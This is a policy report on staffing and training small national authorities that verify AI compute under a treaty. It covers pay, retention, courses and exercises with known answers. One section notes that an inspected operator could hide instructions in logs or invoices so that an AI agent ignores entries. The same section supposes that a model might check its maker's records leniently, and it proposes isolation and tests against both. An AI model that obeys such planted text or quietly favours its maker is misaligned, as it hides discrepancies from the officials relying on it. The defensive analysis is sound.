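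National authorities can also help each other. At their annual meeting in The Hague in November 2024, 200 participants from 128 states discussed how to resolve transfer discrepancies and what customs services should do, according to the OPCW (2025). A small office that has never seen a falsified serial list could learn a good deal from one that has.

### AI agents as assistants

Much of this work is reading documents and comparing lists, which AI agents can do quickly. An agent could pull model numbers from invoices in several languages, match 8,000 serial numbers, or search a scheduler's log for jobs missing from a declaration. Avellar and Grunewald propose something similar for US export controls. Language models would review shipping documents, an automated system would flag missing customer checks, and compliance officers would review all high-risk cases.

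Krawec describes an International Atomic Energy Agency database that collects news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day and attaches an AI-generated estimate of each item's relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry and correct its labels, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. A small authority could use the same arrangement for news about local data centers and chip shipments.

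If an agent halved the time for monthly customs reports and quarterly reconciliations, it would save only 28 of the 344 staff days. Visits, disputes and legal demands would take as long as before. An agent would help more by letting the office read records it would otherwise have to skip, such as 90 days of job logs.

An agent's most dangerous mistake is a false match, because it hides a discrepancy that staff would otherwise investigate. The authority should require the agent to cite a page or line for every match, and should use ordinary software for the arithmetic. The analyst should read every mismatch and a random sample of the matches. Before relying on an agent, the authority could test it by planting 29 errors in old files. An agent that misses a tenth of such errors would have about a 5 percent chance of catching all 29, so a perfect score is reasonable evidence that it misses fewer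 than a tenth. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including forged papers that look tidy.

The operator writes many of the documents that the agent reads, and could hide instructions in a log or invoice to ignore certain entries. The agent should therefore not be able to change the ledger, send messages or close a case.

A harder problem arises if the company that made the model is also under inspection, perhaps as a tenant at the example facility. If the agent runs on that company's servers, the company could learn which records interest the officials before they visit, and it could withdraw the service during a dispute. The model might also check its maker's records less strictly, whether or not anyone intended that, and officials would find this hard to notice.

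The authority can avoid the first two dangers by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own server with no internet connection. One server with eight accelerators can run many such models and is well under the 16-H100 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. To test for leniency, an official could run the model on the same records twice, once with the company's name replaced, and compare the findings. A model might still recognize its maker's log format, so for important cases the authority should also use a second model from an unrelated company and have a person read the original records.

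An AI assistant that points an analyst to line 40,000 of a log needs much less trust than an AI system acting as a neutral judge between states, because the analyst can check the line. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI verifier could be very useful, because it could examine secret code and report only whether the rules were followed, but they think it depends on favorable developments in the technology.

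## How scarce the expertise is, and what keeps staff

AI experts are expensive and hard to hire, but the authority needs a machine-learning specialist for only 30 of the estimated 344 staff days a year. Most of the remaining days go to people who read customs papers, contracts and logs, and who come from different labor markets.

Counts of the "AI workforce" tend not to show these differences. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that these counts combine people who build AI systems with people who use AI tools in other jobs and people whose tasks AI may change. Counting only the builders, it estimated about 519,000 in the United States in March 2026, less than 1 percent of all employment. Very few of them will have any experience with customs entries.

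### Which posts are hard to fill

The customs analyst and the legal officer should be the easiest to find, because every government already employs people who audit importers and trace company ownership. The authority will compete for them with the customs service and the tax office rather than with AI companies such as OpenAI. Nearly all recruits will need training on AI accelerators.

Power engineers are harder to find, and the shortage is growing. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53 percent of data center operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent a year earlier. The share reporting a gap in electrical skills rose from 25 percent in 2023 to 38 percent, and 34 percent reported a gap in mechanical skills. These figures count operators rather than vacancies, so an operator with one empty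 post counts the same as an operator with fifty.

Uptime Institute's *UI Staffing Survey 2025* (2025) found that the shortage is worst among junior facilities staff. This makes it less of a problem for an authority that needs one experienced engineer for about 30 days a year. Donnellan and colleagues attribute part of the shortage to senior operations staff retiring, and a retired engineer may well want part-time work like this. The authority would have to check whether the engineer still holds shares in a former employer.

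The cloud or network engineer is probably the hardest permanent post to fill. Operators, cloud companies and equipment makers all want people with these skills and hire them from each other. In the 2026 survey, 28 percent of operators had lost staff to competitors and 10 percent to employers outside the industry.

The best guide to how hard it is to hire and keep a machine-learning specialist is the experience of public bodies that test AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, so governments can hire such people. Its much smaller US counterpart receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, and has lost staff, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

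The European Commission's AI Office lies somewhere in between. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. It had attracted some strong researchers but still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* later reported more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit.

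Enforcement has made the shortage more pressing. The Commission gained powers to demand access to frontier models in August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two units that enforce the rules at 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. Filling every post would still bring the total to only about 111. The think tank Pour Demain recommends 160 by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A small country should not plan on having its own full-time specialist.

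People who research AI verification itself are the scarcest. Naci Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people and calls the field tiny and short of talent and money. The AViD workshop in May 2026 drew more than 100 people, though some may work on verification only part of the time. For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that all of AI safety employed the equivalent of 1,100 full-time people.

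Funding has also been scarce. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one line of research on verification hardware, and say that most of the specific problems they list had received little or no work by early 2025. Cankaya calls for chip designers, cryptographers, optical network experts and hardware security specialists, among others. A small authority needs almost none of these people unless it tries to build its own monitoring equipment. The inspectorate would need many of them, and if it were short of them, the small authority would have to wait a long time for a repeat run or a signature test.

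### Whether frontier salaries are the right comparison

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They add that arms control has usually recruited from fields with few private-sector alternatives, whereas industry would compete for AI inspectors.

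The comparison is fair for an inspectorate that has to examine frontier models and repeat training runs. For a national authority it applies to one role out of five, and to about 9 percent of the work. The cost of that role depends on the daily rate, here assuming 200 working days a year:

| Annual salary | Cost per day | Cost of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 (lowest inspector pay) | $400 | $12,000 |
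| $130,000 (highest inspector pay) | $650 | $19,500 |
| $500,000 (low end for senior frontier engineers) | $2,500 | $75,000 |
| $3 million (high end) | $15,000 | $450,000 |

At the low end of frontier pay, 30 days of an engineer's time would cost less than the lowest-paid inspector earns in a year. A small authority could afford that if it had to. Availability is the bigger obstacle, because frontier engineers rarely take 30-day contracts and their employers would probably forbid it. But a university researcher who has trained models on a few hundred accelerators can read a training log and spot a missing job, so the authority doesn't need someone who could design the next frontier model.

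For the other roles, the authority competes mainly with the pay at nearby data centers, which an official can roughly estimate from the operators' job advertisements. The gap between public and private pay may be small for a customs analyst and large for a network engineer. In a country with low civil service pay, even a modest private salary could lead all the staff to leave. The authority should therefore set pay separately for each post, because raising every salary to compete with AI companies would mean overpaying for most of its work.

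### Europe's list of required skills

The EU AI Act requires every member state to give its national authorities enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and data computing, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70*. The staff must also understand personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Each state must assess its needs every year.

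The list suits an authority that polices AI products, but it omits expertise in electrical power, customs records and company ownership, which is most of what an authority that verifies AI compute needs. It also doesn't define "in-depth" or "sufficient", so a state with two lawyers and a part-time engineer could claim to comply.

According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 countries, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found. Some of the others may have chosen an authority without completing the formalities. Naming an authority is easier than staffing it, because it takes a political decision and perhaps a law, but no experts.

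It is harder to establish whether small states have the staff. Article 70 requires every member state to report to the Commission every two years on its authorities' money and staff, and to say whether they are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to a board of member states for discussion, but the article doesn't require anyone to publish them, so a small state could report a serious shortage without its own parliament hearing of it.

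A computing treaty could improve on this by listing tasks instead of subjects. It could require each authority to show each year that it can reconcile one importer's records with a manufacturer's serial list, convert a meter reading into a range of servers, and trace one tenant to its ultimate parent. A state could then pass with borrowed staff or fail despite its staff's impressive job titles. The treaty should also require states to publish the results without company names.

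### New competitors for the same people

AI companies will soon need more people with the skills to audit them. In September 2026, several signed a White House plan for independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed that by the end of the month they would hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*).

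That makes six audit contracts and six internal teams within a few weeks. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits, so the demand may be smaller than it looks. Most of it will be for people who can test models and security controls, which hurts the AI Office and the safety institutes far more than an authority that needs a customs analyst. International bodies may add to the competition. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, are leading an initiative for a body to monitor AI safety, and that the EU has backed it.

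In the longer run, audit firms may ease the shortage. They will train people to read logs and question engineers, and some of those people will later want a less demanding job, which a national authority could offer.

### What keeps staff

Ordinary turnover can disrupt a three-person office even if its staff are content. If each permanent employee has a 15 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one leaves is about 39 percent in one year and 77 percent over three. Each departure removes a third of the permanent staff and, if the analyst leaves, much of the knowledge of past discrepancies.

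Higher pay is the obvious remedy, and the UK offers a worked example. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a 2026 job advertisement, splits the salary into a normal civil service base and a technical allowance:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | £65,000–75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | £85,000–95,000 |
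| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | £105,000–115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | £125,000–135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up between 39 and 50 percent of total pay, so at most it roughly doubles base pay. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to base pay, which makes the allowance cheaper for the government than an ordinary raise of the same size. A small authority could offer its network engineer a similar allowance without changing the rest of the civil service pay scale. The institute's size suggests that the package attracts people, but it doesn't show how many would have joined or stayed without the allowance.

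Private operators' experience is less encouraging, since raising pay gives an employer little advantage when its competitors do the same. Many operators have raised salaries for years to keep their staff, according to Donnellan and colleagues, yet the share reporting that other employers had hired their staff away was 33 percent in both 2025 and 2026.

Some people stay for other reasons. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the AI Security Institute and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls it his favorite job to date and mentions access to senior decision-makers, talented colleagues, and research that feeds directly into policy. He left the institute to move back to California for family reasons. Irving was encouraging readers to apply for his old job, so his account is bound to be favorable. A small authority can offer access to ministers, perhaps more easily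 than the UK can, but it can't offer a hundred technical colleagues.

Secondment avoids part of the problem of keeping staff. A power engineer on loan from the energy regulator keeps a permanent job, a pension and colleagues there, so the authority doesn't have to provide a career. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* mentions secondments alongside ordinary employment, which suggests the institute uses them but doesn't show whether they succeed. The main risk is that the regulator recalls its engineer during a power shortage, so the agreement should require several months' notice and name a substitute.

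Under a service bond, an employee who leaves early repays the cost of training. Governments have long used such bonds for pilots and doctors. Bodies that oversee AI are too new to offer much evidence, since the UK institute dates from 2023 and the EU's office from 2024. Suppose training costs $20,000. A machine-learning specialist who moved from a $130,000 salary to $500,000 would recover that from the raise in about three weeks, before tax. A network engineer who moved to a local data center for an extra $20,000 a year would need a full year. A bond might therefore keep the network engineer for a while, but not the machine-learning specialist. It may also put off applicants, and a rich employer can pay it on a new hire's behalf.

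Career prospects are harder to provide in an office of three people. Uptime Institute found that colocation companies offer more mentoring and shorter shifts than firms that run their own data centers, yet still have higher turnover. This suggests that mentoring isn't enough to keep staff, but it doesn't show that mentoring fails, because the companies may offer these benefits in response to losing people. A government could count a term at the authority toward promotion in the customs service or the energy regulator, which would cost little and give analysts a career path beyond the authority.

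Stable leadership is an even less expensive way to keep staff. In April 2026, the US government hired a director for its AI testing center and fired that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months. ABC News doesn't link this to the other departures, but a specialist with several job offers would surely notice the turnover.

### Fixed terms and limits on moving

The OPCW limits its staff to seven years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the limit already causes brain drain but give no figures. Even if everyone stays for the full term, one in seven leaves every year, or about 14 of the roughly 100 people who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. Those still there would have worked at the OPCW for only three and a half years on average. The EU's AI Office has a similar limit. In a recruitment call, the European Commission (2026) offers one-year contracts, extendable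 to six years in total.

Fixed terms make it harder for a company or a state to cultivate an inspector for decades, and they bring in people with recent knowledge. Recent knowledge matters for machine learning, where Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect capabilities to change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, but much less for import records. A small authority should probably use fixed terms only for its specialist, on a renewable contract of two or three years. To reduce the risk that a permanent analyst grows too close to the operator, another official could lead every second visit.

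If the authority uses fixed terms, it should stagger them. With three seven-year terms that start 28 months apart, only one person leaves at a time. If all three start when the treaty takes effect, the whole office leaves at once seven years later.

Limits on staff moving to inspected firms do more to protect the authority than to retain staff. An official who hopes to work for the operator has a reason to inspect it leniently, and one who has just moved there knows how the authority chooses its samples. A waiting period of six or twelve months reduces both risks. But in a country with one large data center, it may bar a network engineer from the only suitable private job nearby, and many good candidates would refuse such terms. Paying the person during the wait would make the rule fairer. Six months at $130,000 a year costs $65,000, which is a large sum for a small office but one it would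 seldom have to pay. The ban could also cover only work that deals with the authority, while the duty to keep secrets has no end date.

### When the only experts work for the operator

In a small country, the people who understand the example facility's cooling loop and network probably built them. They work for the operator, its suppliers or its tenants. The authority needs their knowledge, but they have something to lose if the authority finds a problem.

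Experts with ties to the operator are more likely to omit or soften a concern than to lie outright. An engineer who maintains the cooling plant may honestly believe that a strange reading comes from a faulty sensor, because such readings usually do, and never mention the other possibility. A consultant who hopes for the operator's next contract, or a university laboratory that relies on the operator for free computing time, may word a finding so softly that nobody acts on it.

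The authority can use the operator's staff to run equipment, as long as its own officials choose what to test and read the results. The operator's staff should not decide whether a discrepancy matters. For that, the authority needs at least one person whose income doesn't depend on the site, even if that person knows less about it. External auditors paid by the company, as in Megaspeed's census of its accelerators, don't meet this need.

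Hiring from the operator is sometimes the only choice, and it has advantages, because a former employee knows where the spare servers are. The usual safeguard is to keep new recruits away from their old employer's files for a year or two, but in an office that oversees two sites, that would leave a network engineer with little to do. Two neighboring authorities with this problem could swap engineers for log reviews and visits, so that each engineer examines the other's former employer. Each authority would lend its engineer for up to 36 days a year. The two countries would first need a confidentiality agreement, and preferably data centers with different owners.

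All staff and contractors should declare their shareholdings, recent employers, close relatives at inspected firms and any job talks with those firms. The legal officer can keep the register, but someone outside the office should check the legal officer's own entry. In a town where the data center is the largest employer, nearly everyone will have something to declare, so the authority should decide case by case who may work on which file. A rule that excluded everyone with a relative at the site might leave the authority with no staff.

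## Training staff for the work

A small authority will mostly recruit people who know customs, law or networks but have never worked with AI accelerators, so it will have to train them. Nobody seems to have published a course in AI verification for national officials, but much of the work resembles what customs officers, staff of chemical weapons authorities and nuclear test-ban analysts already learn in courses of two days to a month.

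### What takes weeks and what takes years

A first course for the three permanent staff might look like this:

| Subject | Who takes it | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty duties and handling secrets | All three | 2 |
| Power and cooling arithmetic | All three | 3 |
| Import reconciliation | Analyst, network engineer | 8 |
| Sampling and checks at the rack | Analyst, network engineer | 3 |
| Rental contracts, ownership and TPP | Legal officer, analyst | 8 |
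| Job schedulers and links between sites | Network engineer | 3 |
| Arithmetic of training runs | Network engineer | 2 |

The training comes to 24 days for the analyst, 21 for the network engineer and 13 for the legal officer. The total of 58 days is about half the time the staffing estimate sets aside each year for management, training and procedures. Each person also learns enough of a colleague's job to cover an absence.

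The arithmetic takes so little time to learn because it uses only multiplication and division. On the first day, trainees could practice converting units and calculating IT load from facility power. On the second, they would use readings to estimate a range for the number of servers, and on the third they would read the meters in a real building. Reconciliation takes longer to learn because the paperwork is messy. An accountant already knows how to match two ledgers, but has to learn which tariff codes a server may be declared under and why one rack can appear as 72 items.

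Training logs are much harder to judge. Suppose the loss in a log jumps on the fortieth day and recovers two days later. The cause could be a bad batch of data, an unsuitable setting or a faulty chip. Someone could also have joined the logs of two different runs at that point. A beginner can check that the dates and token counts add up, but someone who has watched many runs fail is far more likely to know which explanation fits.

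Diagnosing a cluster is similar. If a site reports 20 percent utilization, the reason may be a slow network switch, overloaded storage, or one overheating server that delays all the others. An engineer who has run clusters for years knows what to test first. Recruits should therefore learn to recognize when they need a specialist and what information to send them.

The day counts are judgments, and so is the claim that logs and clusters take years to learn. Past inspections offer some support for keeping most of the training simple. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that on-site inspections between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, mostly involved simple measurement. But those inspectors were checking weapons, and they didn't measure anything much like a training log.

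### Courses for customs officers

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) teaches customs officers to recognize goods that weapons programs want. NNSA (2004) announced this commodity identification training and planned to run it with 11 countries by the end of November 2004. Latvia had already formally adopted it.

Sandia National Laboratories' *International Nonproliferation Export Control Program* (2011) describes a course that groups goods by what they look like instead of what they do. An officer who opens a crate sees a shape, labels and packaging, but may not know what the item is for. The training therefore concentrates on appearance, markings, size, weight and price. A reference tool has an entry for each item that officers can print for use in the field. Officers can search it by tariff code or company name, and countries can translate it and host their own version.

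The same format would suit accelerators. An entry for a server with eight H100s would show it from the front and with the lid off, and give its weight, usual packaging, price range and likely tariff codes. An officer who finds a 130-kilogram box labeled "computer components" could compare it with the picture.

Officers also need somewhere to send hard cases. *SRNL Supports Nonproliferation and Trade Through Training* (Mack, 2024) describes a three-day course for Italian customs that trained front-line officers and "reach-back" specialists together. The officers learned what information to send when an item looks suspicious, and the specialists learned to assess it quickly, sometimes within hours of a ship's departure. A small authority could be the reach-back office for its country's customs service and send the cases it can't resolve to the inspectorate.

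Handling the goods seems to be an important part of these courses. NNSA's *FY 2018 Impact Report* (2019) describes a two-day workshop at Los Alamos where US enforcement staff could see detonators and flash X-ray equipment up close. For a course on AI hardware, a broken server that trainees can take apart would be enough.

These programs publish little about their results. The Wisconsin Project reports in *Government-Sponsored Risk Report Outreach Expanded* that it trained some 200 officials in export control across 16 countries, or about 12 per country. These figures don't show whether the officials stopped more shipments afterward.

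### Courses for national authorities

The OPCW trains the staff of chemical weapons authorities, whose duties are closest to those in this treaty. Its *Call for Applications for an Online Training Course* (2023) describes a course that ran for almost four weeks in early 2024. Applicants first had to complete four online modules. Participants then studied at their own pace and attended two three-hour live sessions, where they filled in declarations using the OPCW's software and went through a mock inspection.

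The OPCW (2022) reports that an earlier round drew 19 people from 12 states, including Togo, Malawi and Estonia. The format is cheap and suits officials who can't leave a small office for a month. But six hours of live teaching gives them very little practice, and they can't learn to search a computer hall online.

In a 2026 chemical weapons inspection course in Malaysia, participants played the inspectors at a working industrial plant, reviewing its declarations and questioning its staff, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*. The organizers also grouped countries with similar chemical industries. An AI verification course that did the same would teach countries with one or two large data centers together, rather than alongside the United States.

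The nuclear test ban is the best model for technical analysis. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of sensors. Member states can set up national data centers to analyze the readings, and the CTBTO gives them free software called "NDC in a box".

The CTBTO trains staff in stages. *NDC Training 2.0* (Agrebi, Al-Dulaimi and colleagues, 2017) describes online modules, then two weeks of mostly hands-on work, then a month of advanced training. Experts may later visit the trainees' office to check that its computers, software and staff can do the job. By the end of 2016, the CTBTO had held 91 courses for 1,360 participants from 89 states, an average of 15 per course.

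Even with training, new data centers reported too few staff, unreliable power and poor internet connections, and the equipment the CTBTO donated sometimes failed because of worn-out batteries or badly kept rooms. An AI inspectorate should therefore visit each authority a few months after the course and watch its staff process real records from one quarter.

The program has kept growing. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts about 560 participants, including station operators and other experts, at 24 events in 2025. Since 2022, 17 states have set up or revived a national data center with the organization's support. That figure is the closest to a measured result in any of these programs, but it can't be credited to training alone because the states also received equipment and diplomatic encouragement. The CTBTO is still developing ways to measure what its training achieves, eight years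 after Agrebi and colleagues said such work was under way.

### Exercises with known answers

An AI authority could measure competence from the start by giving trainees cases whose answers the trainer knows. The nuclear test-ban community has done this since 2007 with exercises run by Germany's data center.

In the 2024 exercise, a fictional state called Andlantis accused its neighbor, Bezores, of testing a nuclear weapon. Ross, Steinberg and colleagues built the case around a real earthquake in the Azores, as they describe in *The challenging multi-technology scenario of the NPE 2024*. They altered the seismic data to look like an explosion, invented sound recordings and added a fake measurement of radioactive xenon. Andlantis's clock was also two hours off. The real international data showed an ordinary earthquake and normal levels of xenon, so the correct conclusion was that no test had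 taken place. Ross and colleagues don't report how many participants reached that conclusion, the result a trainer would most want to know.

An AI authority's training exercises should include a case in which a foreign government alleges secret AI training at an honest site and supplies a misleading power chart. Otherwise, trainees will come to expect a violation in every exercise and learn to find one even when there is none.

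**The ledger.** The trainer prepares papers for 22 consignments, like those in the example facility's ledger, and plants an error in eight. One consignment appears twice, another was only in transit, and a third contains H200s recorded as H100s. One invoice is a tidy forgery that hides the loss of 50 servers. Suppose two trainees return these results:

| | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, out of 8 | 7 | 6 |
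| Clean consignments flagged, out of 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Staff days spent on false alarms, at 2 each | 10 | 0 |
| Servers affected by missed errors | 1 | 51 |

Trainee A did better for this job than Trainee B, despite making six mistakes to B's two. A missed only a one-server typing error, though A's false alarms caused two weeks of unnecessary work. B raised no false alarms but missed the forgery. The pass mark should therefore weight misses by the number of servers, rather than just counting mistakes. One reasonable rule would allow no missed error of ten servers or more and at most five false alarms among the 14 clean consignments. The trainer should set the rule before anyone takes the test.

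One exercise is weak evidence of a trainee's skill, because finding seven of eight errors is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 53 to 98 percent. If the trainee finds 35 of 40 over five exercises, the range narrows to about 74 to 95 percent. This favors a short exercise every quarter over one final exam.

**The meter.** Here the trainee estimates the size of a real cluster from its power readings. The answer should be a range that the trainee thinks has an 80 percent chance of containing the true number. Statisticians have a standard score for this, in which lower is better:

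**score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the range misses the truth**

The factor of 10 is 2 divided by the 20 percent chance of being wrong. Suppose a university has 120 servers with eight H100s each, and its meter shows 1.52 megawatts. The trainee knows that PUE is between 1.2 and 1.4, that network and storage equipment draws 0.09 megawatts, and that a busy server draws between 8.4 and 10.2 kilowatts.

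| Answer | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 to 140 servers | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 101 to 111 servers | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 0 to 500 servers | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The first trainee carried both uncertainties through the calculation. The second assumed a PUE of 1.3 and the manufacturer's rating, then gave a margin of five servers either way. The third gave an answer too vague to be wrong. This score rewards honesty about how much a reading can show, which is the habit an inspector most needs.

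In the declaration exercise, the trainer prepares three files from a finished training run. One is accurate. Another declares half the real number of parameters, which trainees could detect from the size of the saved model files. For the third, the trainer deletes 20 days of jobs from the scheduler's list but leaves the power record unchanged. Each trainee gets one file and has to say what, if anything, is wrong, and which record to request next. A recruit should be able to handle all three after the course. A harder version, with two logs spliced together, would test whether the outside specialist has the skills listed on their résumé.

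The Wisconsin Project's *Enhanced Risk Report Training, Supporting Cargo Targeting* mentions export-control exercises modeled on a real interdiction. The Malaysian airport seizures could be the basis for a similar exercise once the court cases are over.

Exercises can also expose weaknesses in an office's procedures. In September 2017, NNSA helped officials from several Philippine agencies test their proposed export licensing procedures in two simulated cases. The next year's workshops were based on the gaps they found. Before spending money on courses, a new AI authority could test its own procedures by walking through one missing-server case with customs, the energy regulator and the police. They might discover, for example, that nobody has the legal power to open a crate in the free zone.

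### Real data from public clusters

Invented data lacks the errors found in real records. Meters lose readings, technicians mistype serial numbers and jobs crash, and a trainee who has never seen this may mistake it for evasion. Companies are unlikely to share such records, but universities and national laboratories also run accelerators and have fewer commercial secrets. Vercellino and colleagues' power measurements came from a national laboratory.

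Switzerland has an especially useful example for training staff. Researchers trained the language model Apertus on the country's public supercomputer, Alps, which has more than 10,000 accelerators, and published both the finished model and the training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and processed 15 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A trainer could check a trainee's answer against the actual training run. The exercise would need to hide the model's name and scale the numbers so that trainees couldn't look up the answer.

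A cluster's own staff could prepare the records in a few steps:

1. Replace the names of users and projects with codes.
2. Remove file names, program code and anything typed by users.
3. Keep each job's start, end and number of accelerators, along with the power readings and chip counters.
4. Move every date by exactly 52 weeks, which preserves weekdays and seasons.
5. Keep the real answers in a separate file that only the trainer can open.

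The dates in all the records have to shift by the same amount, or the power readings will no longer match the jobs. Large jobs may still be recognizable, since few research groups can use a thousand accelerators for a month. The cluster's operators should ask those groups for permission or wait until they have published their results.

Public clusters differ from commercial ones in ways that could mislead trainees. They run climate models and physics simulations alongside AI workloads, in many short jobs, and they rarely have resellers. Trainees therefore also need some practice at a commercial site. An operator might agree to lend an empty hall or share old meter data from a hall it has since refitted. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes that the Australian government support voluntary pilots in which data centers install verification instruments and give researchers access.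 Trainees could practice at the same sites.

### Keeping the material current

Course material on AI hardware goes out of date much faster than material on chemicals. Inspectors taught to count eight accelerators per box will be confused by a rack that holds 72. Liquid cooling changes what power usage effectiveness (PUE) includes and which pipe to measure. A 2023 lesson on training runs would probably cover little beyond pretraining. Scher and Thiergart list progress in algorithms and in multi-site training among the core difficulties of verification, and both change what an official should look for.

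Methods such as reconciliation, sampling and unit conversion will work the same way on any chip, so they last much longer than chip specifications, weights, tariff codes and legal thresholds. The authority should therefore keep the methods in one manual and the perishable data in a short, dated sheet. One person could check the sheet every quarter and after each major chip release. If the inspectorate maintained a common sheet and software package, as the CTBTO does for its data centers, small authorities would avoid most of this work.

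Trained staff also forget what they have learned. In 2025, the CTBTO moved everyone on its roster of trained stand-in inspectors to "pending refresher" until they had passed two timed online tests. A small authority could easily do the same, with one test on a ledger and another on a meter reading. The OPCW's online course doesn't accept anyone who has taken it in the past five years. That may be a fair way to share out places, but five years is too long to wait in this field. An official who trained when the H100 first shipped in late 2022 would have to wait until late 2027.

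With three permanent staff, the authority also has to plan for departures. Written procedures help only if they include the steps that experienced analysts do without thinking. For test-ban training, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022) switched to electronic notebooks that include every processing step needed to reproduce the exercise. An analyst could keep the quarterly reconciliation in the same form, with each calculation next to the reason for it.

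A good way to test a procedure is to have somebody else follow it. Once a year, the network engineer could repeat an old reconciliation using only the notebook and compare the result with the analyst's. If the engineer counts 1,048 servers and the analyst counted 1,060, the notebook is probably missing a step, which the analyst can add while still working at the authority.

The authority also needs a record of who can do what. One simple format is the US Department of Energy's "qualification card". The department's *Upcoming Training Events* describes it as a record of required training, reading and demonstrated skills, which managers can also use to justify budgets. The analyst's card might show the date and score of their last ledger exercise. When someone resigns, the remaining staff can see which skills the office is about to lose.

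### Proposals for shared training

Existing proposals focus more on research than on teaching officials. The Lowy Institute wants Australia to fund a verification research program, planned jointly by the country's AI Safety Institute and the office that handles its nuclear and chemical treaty duties. It points out that the two currently have no connection. If a small country put its AI authority beside an existing treaty office, new staff would have colleagues who have already escorted inspectors and prepared declarations.

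Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a two-day event in April 2026 where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students worked with historical inspection data. Events like this can attract people to the field, but two days is too short to learn how to reconcile a ledger.

Baker (2023) argues for starting with a limited verification system that states can strengthen later, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Training could also start small, with a few willing countries running the ledger and meter exercises on public clusters now, without a treaty, to find out which parts officials get wrong.

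Regional courses would make sense after that. In June 2018, for example, NNSA and Argentina's nuclear regulator held a workshop in Buenos Aires for national inspectors from every country in the Americas with nuclear facilities. Relying on one central provider risks delays. CTBTO's *Capacity Building and Training* lists six courses and workshops, planned for September to December 2026, that the organization has postponed until further notice. A new analyst in a three-person office can't wait for a postponed course, so the basic modules should always be available online.

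Small authorities also hire too few people to justify running their own courses. If 15 percent of permanent staff leave each year, an authority with three permanent staff will hire a replacement about once every two years. Twenty such authorities would together hire about nine people a year, enough to fill one small shared class.
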